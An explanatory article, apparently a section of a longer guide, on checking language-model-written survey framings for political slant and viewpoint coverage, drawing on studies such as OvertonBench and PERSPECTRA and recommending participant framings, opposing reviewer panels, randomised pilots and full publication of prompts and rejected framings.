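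Poole-Dayan and colleagues later had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how people would rate newer models on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of all eleven models. Readers had judged an earlier Gemini model closest to neutral. o4-mini, which had the best coverage on political questions, was among the models readers found most slanted. Across the seven models in both studies, those with less perceived slant tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but a set of framings needs separate checks for slant and coverage.

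The scores depend on some very small groups. About 60 people answered each question, and the program divided their views on firing government workers into 19 groups. On diversity programmes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four groups, which made up 1.7 percent of participants, or about one person. For the 45 non-political questions, the reference set also included eight statements written by an OpenAI model, because the earliest participants had no human statements to vote on.

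OvertonBench also tests single answers, while a survey designer has a whole set of questions. But its rating question would be easy to adapt. A designer could show people the full set, ask how well it represents their perspective, and compare the ratings of people with different views.

### How much of the human range do models reach?

Full coverage is too strict a standard, because even a second group of people would not repeat everything the first group said. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, therefore compared models with people. They split human responses into two equal samples and measured how much of the first the second covered. They then replaced the second sample with the same number of model-written texts.

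A program placed all the texts on a map by meaning. A model reached a human response if at least one of the model's texts was close enough to it, and a model's text was within the human range if it was close to at least one human response. The share of human responses reached corresponds roughly to coverage, and the share of model texts within the human range corresponds roughly to validity. The table averages five small open models, each at two temperatures.

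| Task | Human responses reached by models | Human responses reached by other people | Models' texts within human range | Other people's texts within human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 35% | 89% | 94% | 90% |
| Ten unrelated nouns | 39% | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Harry Potter stories | 47% | 89% | 97% | 90% |

The models' texts passed the validity test more often than people's did, but covered at most about half as many human responses. The responses they missed were disproportionately unusual ones. Each added model helped less, and the pooled texts still covered fewer responses than a single human sample did.

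Naming uses for a rope is a very different task from framing a value question, and larger models might do better. The Harry Potter comparison is also uneven, because the human texts were excerpts written for fan sites and the models wrote complete short stories to order. But the method would suit a consultation. A designer could collect concerns from two random groups of residents, then measure how much of the first group's list the second group and the model each cover. If the second group covers 80 percent and the model 45 percent, the model's set is too narrow. The validity column shows that the program can make mistakes, as it wrongly placed 7 to 10 percent of real human responses outside the human range.

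### Can a model count viewpoints?

*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can count the distinct opinions in a text. The researchers took 762 arguments on 100 topics from Kialo, a website that organises debates into points for and against. GPT-4o rewrote each argument in five ways, imitating Reddit comments. The researchers then joined several of these passages, some expressing the same argument, and had 12 models count the opinions.

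The best model, QwQ-32B, gave the exact number 36.2 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 29.2 percent of the time. People did so only 44.0 percent of the time. Some of people's errors may reflect disagreement about where one argument ends and another begins, since the correct count follows Kialo's divisions.

On the 47 texts that every model got wrong, 71.5 percent of the opinion counts were too high. In one case, eight passages contained only four opinions, and four of the passages made the same point about schools, conformity and mental health. Models typically gave a much higher count. A model that checks its own survey questions could therefore report a wide range of opinions when it has mostly written paraphrases.

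The models did better when they had a list of arguments to choose from. Given a rewritten passage and all of Kialo's arguments on the topic, the best model picked the right argument 85.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.6 percent for people. It picked an argument on the right side 95.0 percent of the time, about the same as people. A designer could therefore have people write the list of viewpoints and use a model to match framings to it, with a person checking the doubtful cases. Newer models may count better than these did.

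### Why a model should not be the only judge

A designer can't assume that a model that writes balanced answers will also choose evenly between framings. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models gave varied, balanced answers to questions without a consensus, but took definite positions when they judged other people's arguments on the same kinds of questions. When the arguments were about citizenship for children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants, for instance, the models relied on constitutional precedent.

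Model judges also differ from people about whether a text represents someone. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had people write down their opinion on a public issue and then rate a summary of other people's opinions. Models received the same opinions, summaries and instructions. The correlation between their ratings and people's did not exceed 0.4 on any of the four qualities rated, which included neutrality and representativeness. A small model trained on these human ratings did better, at about 0.48. Only one person rated each item, so random variation in the human ratings would limit how closely any judge could match them.

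Model judges seem to do better when they only have to rank models. In OvertonBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions produced nearly the same ranking as human ratings (correlation 0.88). However, Gemini had read each participant's statement and seven of their other ratings. Averaging those seven ratings would have been almost as accurate, with a typical error of 0.70 points compared with Gemini's 0.66. Gemini also overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage by enough to move it from seventh place to second. Automated judging is cheap enough for a first screening, but it still needs human ratings and can be wrong about the model a designer uses.

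A designer who asks a model whether a set of framings leaves anything out should not state their own opinion in the prompt. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints when the prompt revealed what the user believed.

### What gets lost when a model edits

A designer who collects hundreds of public comments may want a model to condense them into a short list. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models on this task by having them summarise 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. A trained judge scored how well each summary represented each person's opinion, from 0 to 1.

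To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model represented those who said yes less well than it represented the other participants. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07.

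The researchers then used a program to find opinions with unusual content, such as a claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. For most models, these also scored lower, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they picked opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

Of the people who either felt they were in a minority or had unusual arguments, fewer than 10 percent were in both groups. Those who felt they were in a minority often expressed fairly common views hesitantly, while those with unusual arguments usually didn't realise their arguments were unusual. A designer who protects only one group will therefore miss most of the other.

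The gaps are modest, and they come from a trained judge whose scores agree only moderately with people's. But small losses matter when a model writes every question from a summary, because a concern missing from the summary will get no framing. Giving the model more comments may not help, since the summaries' scores stopped improving at about 100 opinions. It would be safer to have a person read the comments that match nothing in the summary.

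### Framings written by participants

The most direct way to find missing viewpoints is to have members of the public write framings before they see the model's. Participants in OvertonBench wrote statements of 75 to 300 characters, about the length of a survey introduction, which shows that this is practical. Other participants can then vote on the framings.

The number of writers determines which minority views are likely to appear. If a share *p* of the public holds a viewpoint, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen people holds it is

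$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 2 percent of the public holds a viewpoint, the chance that a random sample includes at least one person who holds it is 45 percent with 30 people, 87 percent with 100 and 95 percent with 150. The real chances of collecting the viewpoint are lower, because not everyone who holds a view will write it down.

This check finds considerations that the designer and the model both missed, and framings that no real supporter would recognise. It leaves out the views of people who don't take part, and participants can write false or loaded statements. The designer should use the votes to label framings, not to remove them, because otherwise the majority could vote the minority's concerns out of the survey.

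### Reviewers from opposing camps

Reviewers are more likely to notice a slant they disagree with. Jakesch and colleagues found that 30 percent of people who disagreed with a biased writing assistant noticed its slant, compared with 10 percent of those who agreed. If reviewers noticed slants independently at these rates, at least one of five opponents would notice a slant 83 percent of the time, and at least one of five supporters 41 percent of the time. Five reviewers from the designer's own side are therefore a poor substitute for a mixed panel.

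Reviewers from each side should read the whole set and say whether people on their side would put the argument this way and what they would add. If reviewers call a framing weak, they should rewrite it themselves.

Reviewers from opposing camps can catch weak arguments, disputed facts and missing considerations. They can miss assumptions that both camps share, and concerns that don't fit the division between them. They may also object to a fair argument because it is persuasive. They can't reliably tell how a framing will affect the public, since the experts in Kaufman's study failed to predict such effects. No study seems to have tested opposing panels on model-written survey questions.

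### Randomised pilots

A pilot survey can measure how much a framing changes people's answers, which reviewers can only guess. The designer splits the sample at random between the framings, as the General Social Survey did. Kaufman's automated estimate of question bias could flag partisan wording beforehand, but measuring a framing's effect requires people's answers.

Small pilots can detect only large effects. If support is near 50 percent and each framing goes to *n* people, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between two framings is about

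$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

The margin is 14 points with 100 people per framing, 7 points with 400 and 4 points with 1,000. Testing eight framings on 400 people each would take 3,200 participants. With only 100 people per framing, the designer could still compare the four framings for approval with the four against it at a margin of 7 points, because each side would have 400 answers.

A large difference between framings doesn't show that either is biased, because people may be responding to a good reason. Suppose support is 50 percent under a neutral question, 60 percent under the model's framings for approval and 46 percent under its framings against. The arguments against approval may be less persuasive, or the model may have written them badly. The designer can find out by having opponents rewrite the framings against approval and then testing both versions. If support drops to 40 percent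 under the new framings, the model's were too weak.

A pilot reveals effects that nobody expected, but it can't reveal a framing that nobody wrote.

### What to publish

Other people can repeat these checks only if the designer publishes enough detail:

- the model's name and version, the dates of use, and settings such as temperature
- the exact prompts and the number of requests
- every framing the model wrote, including rejected ones, with the reasons for rejection
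- the reference list of viewpoints and who wrote it
- the reviewers' political leanings and their unresolved objections
- the number of respondents and the answers for each framing

Dates matter because a service can change while the model's name stays the same, as Vasilyev found with Claude Opus 5. Readers can check the prompts to see whether the designer described the topic in one side's terms.

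The rejected framings help separate the model's lean from the designer's. Suppose a model writes 24 framings for approval and 16 against it, and the designer keeps 12 for and 4 against. The designer's selection raises the share in favour from 60 percent to 75 percent, but a reader who saw only the final set might blame the model for all the imbalance.

Publishing the details lets a critic add a missing viewpoint, change the weights or run the same questions again. But it doesn't correct anything by itself, and most respondents will never read the details. It also can't show what the designer would have found with a different model or group of reviewers.
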